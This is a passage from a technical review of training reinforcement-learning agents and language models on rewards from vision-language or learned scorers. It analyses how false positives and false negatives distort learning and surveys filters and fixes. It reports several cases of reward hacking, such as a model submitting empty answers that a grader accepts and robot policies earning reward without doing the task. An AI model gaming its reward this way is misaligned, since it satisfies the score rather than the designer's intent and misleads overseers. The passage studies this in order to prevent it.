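The same thing can happen in the corridor. Remove X, and pay the agent c for each step to the right and nothing for each step to the left. One step short of the goal, the agent can finish and collect 1 + c. Or it can step left and right forever, earning c on every second step:

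0.95c / (1 − 0.95²) = 9.74c

Going back and forth is better when c exceeds about 0.114. If each step to the left is penalised by c, every pair of steps loses a little reward, so the loop is no longer worthwhile. Potential-based shaping generalises this remedy. A designer who rewards rises in a VLM's score but ignores the falls would recreate the cyclist's incentive, even with a perfect VLM.

### The argument that false positives are worse

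Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Their argument builds on a method by Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, which speeds up learning by giving the agent a rough guess of how good each state is. The guess is h(s), and it stands in for V*(s), the highest expected return available from state s. The method changes both the reward and the discount factor:

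new reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

new discount factor = λγ

The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the agent faces the original task. At λ = 0, it looks only one step ahead and relies on the guess for everything after that.

Cheng and colleagues proved that the shortfall of any policy splits exactly into two parts. Regret is the part that arises because the agent hasn't yet found the best policy for the altered problem, and more training can reduce it. Bias is the part that arises because the altered problem isn't the original one. They showed that the bias is at most (1 − λ)γ times the sum of two terms:

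- **Underestimation on the best path:** the discounted total of V*(s) − h(s) over the states that the best policy visits.
- **Overestimation on the agent's path:** the discounted total of h(s) − Ṽ*(s) over the states that the agent's own policy visits, where Ṽ* is the highest value available in the altered problem.

The overestimation term is hard to control, because the agent's path changes as it learns. But it can't be positive if the guess meets a condition that Cheng and colleagues call "improvable". In every state, at least one action must promise as much as the guess for that state:

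max over a of [r(s, a) + γh(s′)] ≥ h(s)

Huang and colleagues treat the VLM's score as the source of h. If the score rewards an agent for an instruction it hasn't fulfilled, the agent will have to go back and do the missing part, so the goal is further away than the score implies and h(s) is higher than V*(s). They prove that one such overestimate breaks the condition even if h is not too high in any of the states that can follow. The overestimation term then has no simple limit, and it may grow because overrated states attract the agent, which may find more of them on the way. They argue that false negatives only lower h, so the overestimation term stays at or below zero.

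### Problems with the argument

Huang and colleagues note in their appendix that false negatives increase the underestimation term, so the proof doesn't establish that they are harmless. The researchers still prefer false negatives because the remaining upper bound on the loss is easier to control. However, a higher bound doesn't prove that the loss is larger.

Cheng and colleagues also proved that adding the same number to h in every state changes neither the regret nor the bias. A scorer that overrates every state by 0.3 therefore does no harm, even though Huang and colleagues' definition would count all its scores as false positives. By the same result, withholding 0.3 along the correct route has the same effect as adding 0.3 everywhere else. The guesses need to rise in the right direction. In an example by Cheng and colleagues with ten states in a row, the value of acting at random was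 much too low, but it was a good guess because it followed the same trend as V*.

More seriously, Huang and colleagues treat "improvable" as if it meant "never too high". The condition is stricter, and a false negative can violate it. In the corridor without X, let h equal V* on every square except the last one before the goal, where a false negative sets it to 0. One square further back, h is 0.95, but stepping forward gives a value of 0 and staying gives 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. No action gives 0.95, so the condition fails although h is never too high.

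This also changes the best policy. With λ = 0.5, staying on that square forever is worth 0.86 in the altered problem, while walking on to the goal is worth 0.475. A single false negative therefore makes the agent stop two steps short of the goal and receive none of the task return.

Huang and colleagues also trained their agents differently from what the theory assumes. The theory shortens the agent's horizon by lowering the discount factor to λγ, but their training procedure adds the VLM's score and keeps the full discount factor γ. The agent therefore receives an estimate of future reward again at every step. If h were perfect and λ were 0.5, staying on the last square before the goal would be worth 9.5 and finishing would be worth 1. Huang and colleagues limit this by capping the total score for each instruction, but the proof doesn't cover the cap either.

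Their conclusion may still be right for the setting they studied, and their experiments with simulated rewards containing each kind of error were consistent with it. A simpler argument also supports it. If the designer adds the score to a success-only task reward and the scorer misses everything, the agent is left with the original task, which is hard to learn but has the right best policy. False positives add a new source of reward, which can change which policy is best.

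### When false negatives do harm

That simpler argument fails when the score replaces the task reward, as it does in pretraining. If the scorer never detects the goal in the corridor, the agent gets no reward for reaching it. Parking at X is then the best policy for any b above zero, not only for b above 0.033.

False negatives also change which behavior the agent learns when they affect one way of succeeding but not another. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected correct answers in English, which led the model to answer in Chinese. The arithmetic was still right, so the change did not show up in accuracy. A robot could similarly abandon a safe grasp that the camera captures poorly for a riskier one that it captures well.

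Missed successes, or false negatives, are often most common where the agent most needs the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker, which worked without a reference answer, rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The model learns little from such a checker about the problems it can't yet solve reliably. In another experiment they cite, a model scored 51.82 when trained with an ordinary rule-based checker and 54.46 when the experimenters corrected the checker's false negatives. The loss is modest, but it shows that false negatives can do more than briefly delay learning.

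### Why training finds the errors

Picking the highest of many noisy scores can produce a large overestimate. Suppose 1,000 behaviours are equally good, and their scores differ only because of normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The behaviour with the highest score will typically be overrated by about 0.16.

Training also changes which errors the agent encounters, because the agent learns to repeat behaviour that the scorer overrates and drop behaviour that it underrates. A scorer can therefore have no average bias on a test set but a clear upward bias on the states that a trained agent visits.

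However, an agent can exploit an error only after encountering it, which can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which one language model graded another's mathematics. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the trained model learned to submit empty answers, which the grader accepted.

Once the agent has tried an action, the update depends on the action's advantage, which is its estimated value minus the average for that state. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, approximate the effect of one small update on a response y to a prompt x, where A is the advantage and η the learning rate:

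change in log π(y|x) ≈ ηA ‖∇ log π(y|x)‖²

The learning rate is positive and the squared length of the gradient can't be negative, so the sign of A determines whether the response becomes more or less likely. An error that changes only the size of A changes the speed of learning, but one that flips its sign makes a bad response more likely or a good one less likely.

At the start of the corridor, with X removed, stepping right is worth 0.630, and stepping left and then turning back is worth 0.569. If the agent chooses each direction half the time, the advantages are +0.031 and −0.031. Adding 10 to both estimates changes neither advantage, but adding 0.07 to the estimate for stepping left flips both signs. A smaller error is enough to reverse the update when the two actions are closer in value.

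The same calculation shows why false positives do more damage when success is rare. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the four.

| Correct answers | Checker's error | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | None | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| The first | Accepts the second | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
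| The first | Rejects the first | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| The first two | None | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| The first two | Rejects the second | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |

When only one answer is correct, a false positive makes a wrong answer more likely, while a false negative just means the agent learns nothing from the question. When two answers are correct, a false negative on one makes that answer less likely. False negatives therefore become more misleading as the agent improves and its correct answers are compared with each other.

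Ono and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that flipped signs often cause reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward without doing what the designer wanted. They gave less weight to responses whose sign a small change in the reward model would flip. This method beat the alternatives in most cases on tests of summarising and following instructions. The result fits their assumption, though giving those responses less weight could also help for other reasons.

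Their approximation treats each response separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for many situations, so an update in one also changes behaviour in others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this with a small network that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For every problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one, so the false positive rate was the same in all the runs they compared. They varied only how many problems had the same wrong answer.

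Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%, and the network answered 97.4% of problems correctly. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share after training was 16.0% and accuracy was 84.0%. The ten runs behind the 16.0% ranged from about 2% to 56%, so that figure alone doesn't show that training amplified the error. At three times the learning rate, though, the share rose in all ten runs. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer affected the result.

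The difference arises because the policy uses the same parameters for every problem. Accepting a mistake on one problem makes it more likely on the others too, and rejecting it makes it less likely. Rejections on the other problems therefore counteract a mistake that the checker accepts only once, but nothing counteracts one that it accepts everywhere. If robot policies behave the same way, a VLM that mistakes one unusual pose for success is less harmful than one that reports a grasp whenever the gripper is near an object.

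## What happened when agents were trained on VLM rewards

After testing their VLM scorers, Huang and colleagues used the scorers' rewards to train agents in the same three games. In Minigrid, the agent had to visit at least three objects in the right order in a grid of nine rooms, and the task reward was 1 for the complete sequence and 0 otherwise. In Crafter, the agent had a fixed list of instructions leading up to mining a diamond. For Montezuma's Revenge, they wrote 97 instructions by hand, such as climbing down a ladder or jumping to grab a key.

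All the agents learned with PPO, an actor-critic method. Some received only the task reward, and others also received a VLM reward, a novelty bonus called DEIR, or both. Of the two VLM rewards, Pixl2R scores the latest frame and ELLM- scores the change over a stretch of play. The agent worked on one instruction at a time, and the program moved to the next one once the VLM rewards for the current one totaled 2 within an episode. This happened whether or not the agent had carried out the instruction, so false positives could make the program skip part of the task.

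### VLM rewards against a novelty bonus

Huang and colleagues scored each agent by its success rates s₁, s₂, …, s_N on the N subtasks:

score = exp[(1/N) Σ ln(1 + s_k)] − 1

Because of the logarithm, an agent gains more from learning a new subtask than from perfecting one it already performs well. Scores are comparable only within a game.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from DEIR |
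|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | – |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 | −38% |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 | −27% |

On average, Pixl2R scored 49% lower than DEIR, and ELLM- scored 41% lower. Both also scored below plain PPO in every game, so the agents would have done better without the VLM. In Minigrid, adding Pixl2R to DEIR cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3.

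The three games don't support this result equally well. In Montezuma's Revenge, all the scores are close together and no agent came near to finishing. The agents trained for 8 million frames, while mastering the game takes about a billion. In Crafter, some of the harm came from the instructions, which didn't cover events such as a zombie attack, so even a perfect scorer might have lowered the agent's score. In Minigrid, ELLM-'s score varied by about ±10, so its shortfall against plain PPO could be chance. Pixl2R scored half as much as plain PPO, and its score varied by only ±2.4. This is the clearest case of harm, but Minigrid's abstract graphics also suit VLMs the least of the three games.

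### Rewards for falling off cliffs

Huang and colleagues mapped where agents received VLM rewards in Montezuma's Revenge. The goal was to grab a key and escape from the room, but the rewards covered large areas of it. Agents even received rewards for falling off cliffs. They also tended to repeat easy actions that earned high rewards, such as moving in one direction, instead of learning more complex moves that needed good timing.

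In games without a fixed camera, the researchers counted the steps between each reward and the agent reaching the goal, and found that many rewards came too early. This measure counts every early reward as false, even one that comes a single step before the goal and might be useful guidance. The maps and counts show that false positives were common, but not how much they lowered the score.

### Adding one kind of error at a time

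To separate the effects of false negatives and false positives, Huang and colleagues replaced the VLM with a program that read the agent's true position from the game. One version removed the reward from x% of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at false locations covering x% of the map. The false positives reduced the agents' performance more than the false negatives did.

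However, the same x doesn't produce the same amount of error in both versions. A game has few subgoals and many locations, so false rewards across 10% of the map can far outnumber missed rewards at 10% of the subgoals. The test shows that scattered small rewards can do harm, but not that one false positive does more harm than one false negative.

Another experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to leave through a particular door. The novelty bonus was RND, which rewards an agent for observations it predicts badly. The last column of the table shows the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns sooner.

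| Extra reward | Success rate | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| RND | 100% | 0.550 |
| Perfect scorer | 100% | 0.287 |
| RND and perfect scorer | 100% | 0.608 |
| RND and a scorer that also rewards being near a target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| RND and a scorer that ignores the order of instructions | 16.7% | 0.051 |

The scorer that gave small rewards within a certain radius of a target could reward an agent for falling past it. The scorer that ignored order did more damage. Agents kept walking left to the door to collect the reward for the last instruction, without first fetching the key that opens it.

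Completing every subtask would still have earned the most total reward, so the error may not have changed which policy was best. Policy bias could therefore be zero, even though the agents lost most of the task return. They failed because they stopped finding improvements within the training budget.

Huang and colleagues treat the agent trained with RND alone as if it had a scorer that missed every success. It learned much faster than the agents with false positives, which they take as further evidence that false positives are worse. But without RND, a scorer that misses everything leaves the agent with plain PPO, which never succeeded, while a perfect scorer raised the success rate to 100%. False negatives did little harm here only because the agent could find the door with RND's novelty bonus alone.

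Even with a perfect scorer, the agent was slower than the one trained with RND. The scorer led it along the expert's route, by ladder and conveyor belt, while the RND agent found a shortcut by jumping straight to a rope. Shortcuts also affect the comparison of DEIR with the VLM rewards, where the score counts the subtasks in the instructions. An agent that takes a shortcut can lose points for skipping subtasks.

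### Rising reward without success

The same failure occurred with a newer VLM. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, they gave Qwen3-VL-8B frames from the episode so far and prompted it to output 1 if the robot had completed the task and 0 if it hadn't. They recorded the task reward but never gave it to the agent. Over five runs, the VLM reward rose during training while true success stayed at zero.

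Gumbsch and colleagues attribute this to false positives, since the VLM often labeled the task successful as soon as the arm picked up the nut. Their measurements suggest false negatives mattered too. Before developing a method for rewriting the VLM's instructions, they tested the original ones on clips from three successful demonstrations of each task.

| Task | Completed states rewarded | Unfinished states rewarded |
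|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg (the failing run) | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| Can in its container | 100% | 26.1% |
| Square nut on square peg | 33.3% | 1.4% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% | 0% |

For the nut on the peg, an unfinished state was about nine times as likely to earn a reward as a completed one. The false positive and false negative rates add up to 1.047, and above 1 even random errors make an agent worse. These rates come from expert demonstrations and may differ on the agent's own attempts, but removing only the false positives would probably have left the agent with almost no reward.

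In their other experiments, the researchers asked the VLM for a reward only at the end of each episode, so the agent could not collect false rewards at every step. The agents still learned poorly on the can and square nut tasks, and did worse on the can. On the can task, the VLM had recognised every success but wrongly rewarded 26.1% of unfinished states. If those errors were random, training would take only about a third longer. But they were concentrated around the moment of picking up the can, so the agent could learn a particular behaviour from them. On the square nut task, the VLM had given far fewer false positives and many more false negatives. The worse result on the can fits Huang and colleagues' view that false positives are worse than false negatives, although two tasks of different difficulty are weak evidence.

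Gumbsch and colleagues also compared several VLM rewards on four tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. Agents trained on the true reward reached peak success rates of about 60% to 80%, while most of the VLM rewards produced no meaningful success. All the agents had demonstrations to learn from and received their reward only at the end of an episode, so exploration and delayed reward are unlikely to explain the gap.

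### Early experiments in which agents learned the task

Two studies from 2023 had more encouraging results. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, trained agents in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone. In the house, the agent had to find an object, lift it, or place it near another. On the phone, it had to open a named app. The reward was 1 when CLIP scored the image as a sufficiently better match for the goal than for other possible goals, and 0 otherwise.

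Baumli and colleagues recorded the true reward but never gave it to the agents, which started from random behaviour. The true reward rose as the VLM reward rose. A gap remained between the two, but the researchers never saw the true reward fall while the VLM reward kept rising. They attribute the gap to errors in the VLM reward, but it may also arise because they measured the VLM reward on the training goals and the true reward on goals the agents hadn't trained on.

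The set-up also limited what an agent could gain from a VLM error by ending the episode at the first reward. The agent could not stay in a wrongly rewarded state and collect more reward, but it could still end the episode early with a false success.

Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP to train a simulated humanoid to hold eight poses, describing each with the first sentence they tried. The humanoid succeeded 100% of the time at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits, and 64% of the time at putting its hands on its hips. It never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may have made standing on one leg impossible.

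These percentages describe the best policy from four runs, not the average. One of the researchers watched 100 episodes per pose and counted an episode as successful if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it, so the judging could be biased. However, the researchers picked the policies with the highest CLIP reward, which favours policies that exploit errors in the scorer, and five of the eight still held the right pose.

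### What newer reward models have changed

Since 2023, researchers have moved from general image matchers to models trained specifically to reward robots. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to describe what has changed in a robot video and then estimate progress, using data that included deliberately spoiled attempts. With this model as the only source of reward, robots that started from random behaviour learned 24 of 40 manipulation tasks without demonstrations. With the other reward models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, robots succeeded on fewer than ten. Schroeder and colleagues report that policies trained on rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro quickly found ways to earn reward without doing the task.

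This is a large advance on holding a pose, and it shows that the choice of reward model can decide whether an agent learns anything. But a higher success rate doesn't rule out learned errors. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in *CriticHack* when they trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of several. They used two specialised reward models, Robometer and RoboReward 8B, and the simulator's record of task completion. The arm's starting policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time.

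| Training reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |

Training on either reward model made the arm open both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often. The figures come from five training runs each for Robometer and the simulator's record, and three for RoboReward. The effect also appeared on a real robot without further training. Over 120 attempts per reward, policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record.

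Robometer had looked accurate before training, when it scored the success above the failure in 85% of success-failure pairs from the starting policy. But most of those failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy when training penalises moving too far from the starting policy. The formula multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer attempts both score 0.6, other failures score 0.1, and β is 0.5. From the arm's starting rates, success then rises from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 25%, while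 the low-scoring failures become less common. A wrong behaviour can therefore spread without outscoring success, as long as it outscores the behaviour it replaces.

Luo and colleagues also tested this explanation on a second task, in which the arm had to stack a particular cube with a decoy cube nearby. Before training, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements would lead the arm to stack the decoy more often. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

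These results also make Baumli and colleagues' experiment less reassuring. It checked whether true reward fell while VLM reward rose, and the drawer policies would have passed that test. The bias in the drawer experiment is small when measured by task return. Robometer raised success by 3.7 points less than the simulator's record did, and the uncertainty is about as large as that difference. But task return is the same for opening the wrong drawer as for doing nothing, and the robot's owner may not consider those outcomes equivalent.

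### Why some agents learned and others didn't

The type of task explains part of the difference. A humanoid that has to kneel can stay in the highest-scoring state, so errors in other states do little harm as long as kneeling still scores highest. In a long sequence, the agent has to leave each rewarded state for the next, so a state that is scored too highly can keep it from moving on. Huang and colleagues note that earlier success with VLM rewards in Montezuma's Revenge was confined to individual subtasks. An earlier success in Crafter relied on internal game information and predefined sequences of actions, and the agent did no better than novelty-seeking agents in the original game.

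The most direct evidence on image quality comes from the kneeling task. With the simulator's original graphics, the humanoid succeeded 36% of the time. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. Rocamonde and colleagues also could not train an agent on MountainCar with CLIP rewards until they added realistic textures.

How well the images match RoboReward's training data may also explain its mixed results. It worked well on Lee and colleagues' real robot arm but produced no consistent success in MetaWorld, even after Gumbsch and colleagues tried different ways of converting its grades into rewards. They suspect it transfers poorly from real robots to the simulator, but that can't be the whole explanation, because RoboReward raised success in Luo and colleagues' simulated drawer task.

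Larger models helped in the 2023 experiments. Baumli and colleagues got better agents as they increased CLIP from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents to kneel, the success rate was 0% with three smaller CLIP models and 100% with the largest, with two runs each. The reward had improved gradually with size, so a small improvement in a reward model can turn failure into success. Size predicts performance less well among newer models. Gumbsch and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-32B was no better than the 8B version on two tasks, and SOLE-R1, also an 8B model, outperformed much larger general models. Training on robot videos, including failed attempts, seems to matter more than further size.

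A short training run can make a reward look worse or better than it is. Huang and colleagues trained agents for about a million frames in Crafter and Minigrid, so some of the low scores may reflect slow learning. In the successful experiments, the agents might have found and exploited errors in the reward if they had trained for longer. Rocamonde and colleagues trained for 10 million steps, which makes their result more reassuring for simple poses but not for longer tasks.

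The studies also differ in what they compared and how they judged success.

| Study | Training runs per result | How they judged success | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Not stated; no spread for plain PPO or DEIR | Game's internal record | Plain PPO and a novelty bonus |
| Gumbsch and colleagues | 5 to 10 in simulation, 3 on a real robot | True reward | Training on the true reward |
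| Baumli and colleagues | Not stated | True reward | CLIP models of different sizes |
| Rocamonde and colleagues | Best of 4 for poses, 2 for model size | A researcher's judgement for poses | Different poses and CLIP models |
| Schroeder and colleagues | 3 in simulation, 1 on a real robot | Success rate | Other reward models |
| Luo and colleagues | 3 to 8 | Simulator's record, including the type of failure | Training on the true result |

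Only Huang and colleagues included a novelty bonus in their main comparison. Without one, an experiment can show that an agent learns from a VLM reward, but not that the VLM's judgements help more than a novelty bonus would. This matters most when a success-only task reward is also available, because the agent may then need only exploration to find its first success. A novelty bonus could not replace the VLM for a pose such as kneeling, which has no task reward, because the bonus gives the agent no reason to prefer kneeling to any other new position.

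## Reducing false positives in the reward itself

A designer can filter a VLM's score before it reaches the agent, or correct the model that produces it. Filters work with any scorer and mostly need little extra data, but they can't distinguish a convincing failure from a success. Correcting the scorer can fix this if the designer has the right examples.

### Rewarding each instruction once

Huang and colleagues designed a filter called BiMI, short for "binary mutual information". Instead of letting the rewards for an instruction add up to 2, BiMI gives a single reward and then moves on to the next instruction:

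reward = max(1[score ≥ q] − f, 0)

The term 1[score ≥ q] is 1 if the VLM's score reaches a threshold q, and 0 otherwise. The frequency f is the share of steps on which the score for the same instruction reached q under the previous version of the policy.

Suppose "climb down the ladder" reached the threshold on 30% of steps, often while the agent was doing something else. It then earns a reward of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. "Jump to grab the key" reached the threshold on 2% of steps, so it earns 0.98. The subtraction comes from information theory, where a signal that appears constantly carries little information.

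Giving the reward only once probably helps more than the subtraction, since an instruction that fires on 30% of steps still keeps 70% of its reward. In the corridor example, a one-off false reward of 0.7 at X would still give the agent an incentive to detour there, but the agent would then continue to the goal instead of staying at X.

The single payment also adds a risk, because one false positive is now enough to skip an instruction.

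### Results with and without the novelty bonus

The table uses the same scores as Huang and colleagues' earlier comparison. "Paid once" means the single reward without the subtraction.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR (novelty bonus) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, paid once | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
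| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM-, paid once | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Averaged over the games, BiMI raised Pixl2R's score by 67% and ELLM-'s by 22%, but nearly all of the gain came from Minigrid, where it raised both above plain PPO. Even with BiMI, adding either method's VLM reward to the DEIR novelty bonus gave about the same score there as DEIR alone.

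Montezuma's Revenge gives the best evidence that the VLM's judgements can add something. BiMI and DEIR together scored more than 50% higher than DEIR alone, and BiMI alone also did much worse than the combination. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rarer rewards gave the agent reliable points to aim for, while the novelty bonus kept it exploring between them. The agents also received far fewer rewards for falling off cliffs.

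In Crafter, BiMI lowered the agent's score with both scorers, by about 15% and 13%. The one-time reward alone had raised scores slightly, so the subtraction caused the loss. BiMI lowers the reward for anything that happens often, whether or not the VLM identified it correctly, and a player in Crafter has to drink repeatedly to survive. Even with BiMI and DEIR, the agent didn't reach plain PPO's score in this game with either scorer.

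### Choosing the threshold

Huang and colleagues set the threshold q using recordings of agents that had carried out the instruction, aiming for at least 90% of these successes to pass. This limits missed successes, but because the calculation includes no failures, it doesn't limit how many failures also pass. Their fine-tuned scorers all recognised between 94% and 99% of successes, while precision ranged from 0.17 to 0.98. The least precise scorer recognised 97% of successes, but about five in six of its rewards went to failures.

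Their published pseudocode also appears to contain a mistake. It sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the successes' scores, which would reject about 90% of successes. The high recognition rates suggest that the experiments used a much lower threshold. A threshold at the 10th percentile would accept about 90% of successes.

A designer can instead set the threshold using failures. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, did this for tasks from MetaWorld. They recorded the VLM's scores over the first 10,000 steps, while the agent acted at random, and set a threshold θ that 97% of those scores fell below. Each later score s then passes through a soft gate:

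reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−100(s − θ)))

A score at the threshold gives a reward of 0.5, a score 0.03 above it gives 0.95, and a score 0.03 below it gives 0.05. At 0.1 below, the reward is practically zero, so the agent can no longer build up a large total from weak matches.

Random actions almost never complete a task, so nearly all the background scores come from failures. If a reward above 0.5 counts as positive, the gate therefore keeps the false positive rate at about 3% during random play. It does not limit the rate of missed successes. Its limit on false positives also weakens as the agent improves and reaches near misses that random play seldom produces. For example, a gripper hovering beside the cup may score well above θ, and the gate then raises its reward almost to the maximum.

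Zhou and colleagues added the gated score to the task reward with a weight of 0.05. An agent that stays in a wrongly rated state can therefore keep earning nearly 0.05 per step, the false reward in the hovering example. MARVL partly addresses this by splitting each task into stages with their own instructions and target images. Once the camera image is close enough to the target image, the score switches to the next stage.

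When the researchers removed the gate, the agent took longer to learn to open a door, and its performance at pressing a button collapsed during training. They reported only learning curves for these two tasks, so the size of the effect is hard to state. A moving average and a Kalman filter also suppressed false rewards and let the agents learn, but the moving average sometimes reacted late to real progress, and the Kalman filter gave less consistent results across tasks.

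Models that answer in words allow a similar adjustment. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small VLM on robot attempts labelled as successes or failures. They then accepted an attempt only if the model's probability of answering "yes" exceeded a threshold, and report that this greatly reduced false positives. A video model generated 500 imagined attempts per task and the robot policy learned only from those that passed, so wrongly rejecting a success did little harm because it only discarded one video.

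### Rewarding only confident progress

A filter can also take account of how far the agent has already got. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, built a reward from a single video of a successful attempt. Their scorer compares short video clips with each other and uses no language, but the same gate could work with a VLM that estimates progress. It has four steps:

1. Cut the successful video into overlapping clips of five frames, and give each clip a progress value between 0 and 1 according to its position.
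2. Compare the agent's most recent frames with every clip, and find the best match.
3. Accept the match only if its score reaches that clip's threshold.
4. Give a reward of 1 if the accepted progress is higher than any reached so far in the episode, and 0 otherwise.

Each clip needs its own threshold because some movements score high when compared with almost anything. Yang and colleagues compare the successful video with itself and set each clip's threshold 0.5 below the highest score it receives. To reach the threshold, the agent's movement has to match the clip nearly as well as the demonstration matches itself at that point.

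The last step removes the incentive to hover, since staying at the same level of progress earns nothing. It also removes the cyclist's incentive to go in circles, because moving back and then forward doesn't set a new maximum. A false match near the end of the video also earns little. If the video has 20 levels of progress, an agent that passes through them one by one earns 20, while an agent that jumps straight to the last earns 1. However, an accidental jump leaves the agent without guidance for the rest of the episode, even if it goes on to do the task properly.

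Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding a shirt. The failure earned 1.89 times as much reward as the success without the gate and half as much with it. When the researchers converted four other reward models to the same "new maximum" rule, the failure earned between 0.82 and 0.97 times as much as the success. This is only one pair of attempts, but agents also learned less well without the gate on the two simulated tasks where the researchers tested it, with five training runs each.

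They then used RARM to improve an existing policy on a two-armed robot. The table shows successes out of 30 after 90 training attempts.

| Task | Before training | Success-only reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Passing an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

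When the robot had to pass an object between its arms, training on Robometer's dense reward worked much worse than training on success alone. RARM did better than both on every task. Its advantage can't be attributed to the gate alone, because RARM also had a video of each task to compare against.

### Correcting the scorer

Filters leave the VLM's judgement as it is. Gumbsch and colleagues improved the judgement by rewriting the instruction, using a method called Demo2Reward. It needs a few successful demonstrations, three per task in simulation and ten on a real robot, with a label at each step for whether the task is complete. A second VLM sees a demonstration and some of the first model's mistakes, and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the new wording if it improves this objective:

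share of unfinished states correctly rejected + 0.01 × share of completed states recognised

Because the weight is so small, missing every success lowers the objective by only 0.01, as much as one percentage point of false positives. An instruction that never produces a reward therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and a search that finds one rarely moves on to a better one, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran ten searches per task and kept the best result.

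The chosen instructions describe objects and final positions in more detail, for example by calling the nut a grey circular object. Some are wrong but work better, such as one that calls a blue stick red, which seems to match how the VLM interprets the stick's color.

On the task of placing a can in its container, the new instruction cut false positives from 26.1% to 0%, but also cut recognised successes from 100% to 68.8%. Agents learned the task better with the new instruction, even though the useful signal, 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, fell from 0.739 to 0.688. If errors were random, that drop would have made the new reward slightly worse. The result therefore supports the view that the old errors were harmful because they were concentrated at the moment the arm picked up the can.

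The 0% may be too optimistic, because Gumbsch and colleagues measured it on the same three demonstrations they used to choose the instruction. Those demonstrations all succeed, so the only negative examples in them are moments before the task is finished. They contain no dropped cans or misplaced objects.

The gains in training are better evidence. In MetaWorld, the rewritten instructions raised success rates by up to 40 percentage points. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, they raised success after about 100 attempts by 20 points, to about as high as with the true reward.

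Another approach adjusts the VLM using facts about the environment. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, did this while the agent was training. Their method, SAFT, changes a small set of added weights in the image network, using one of two rules:

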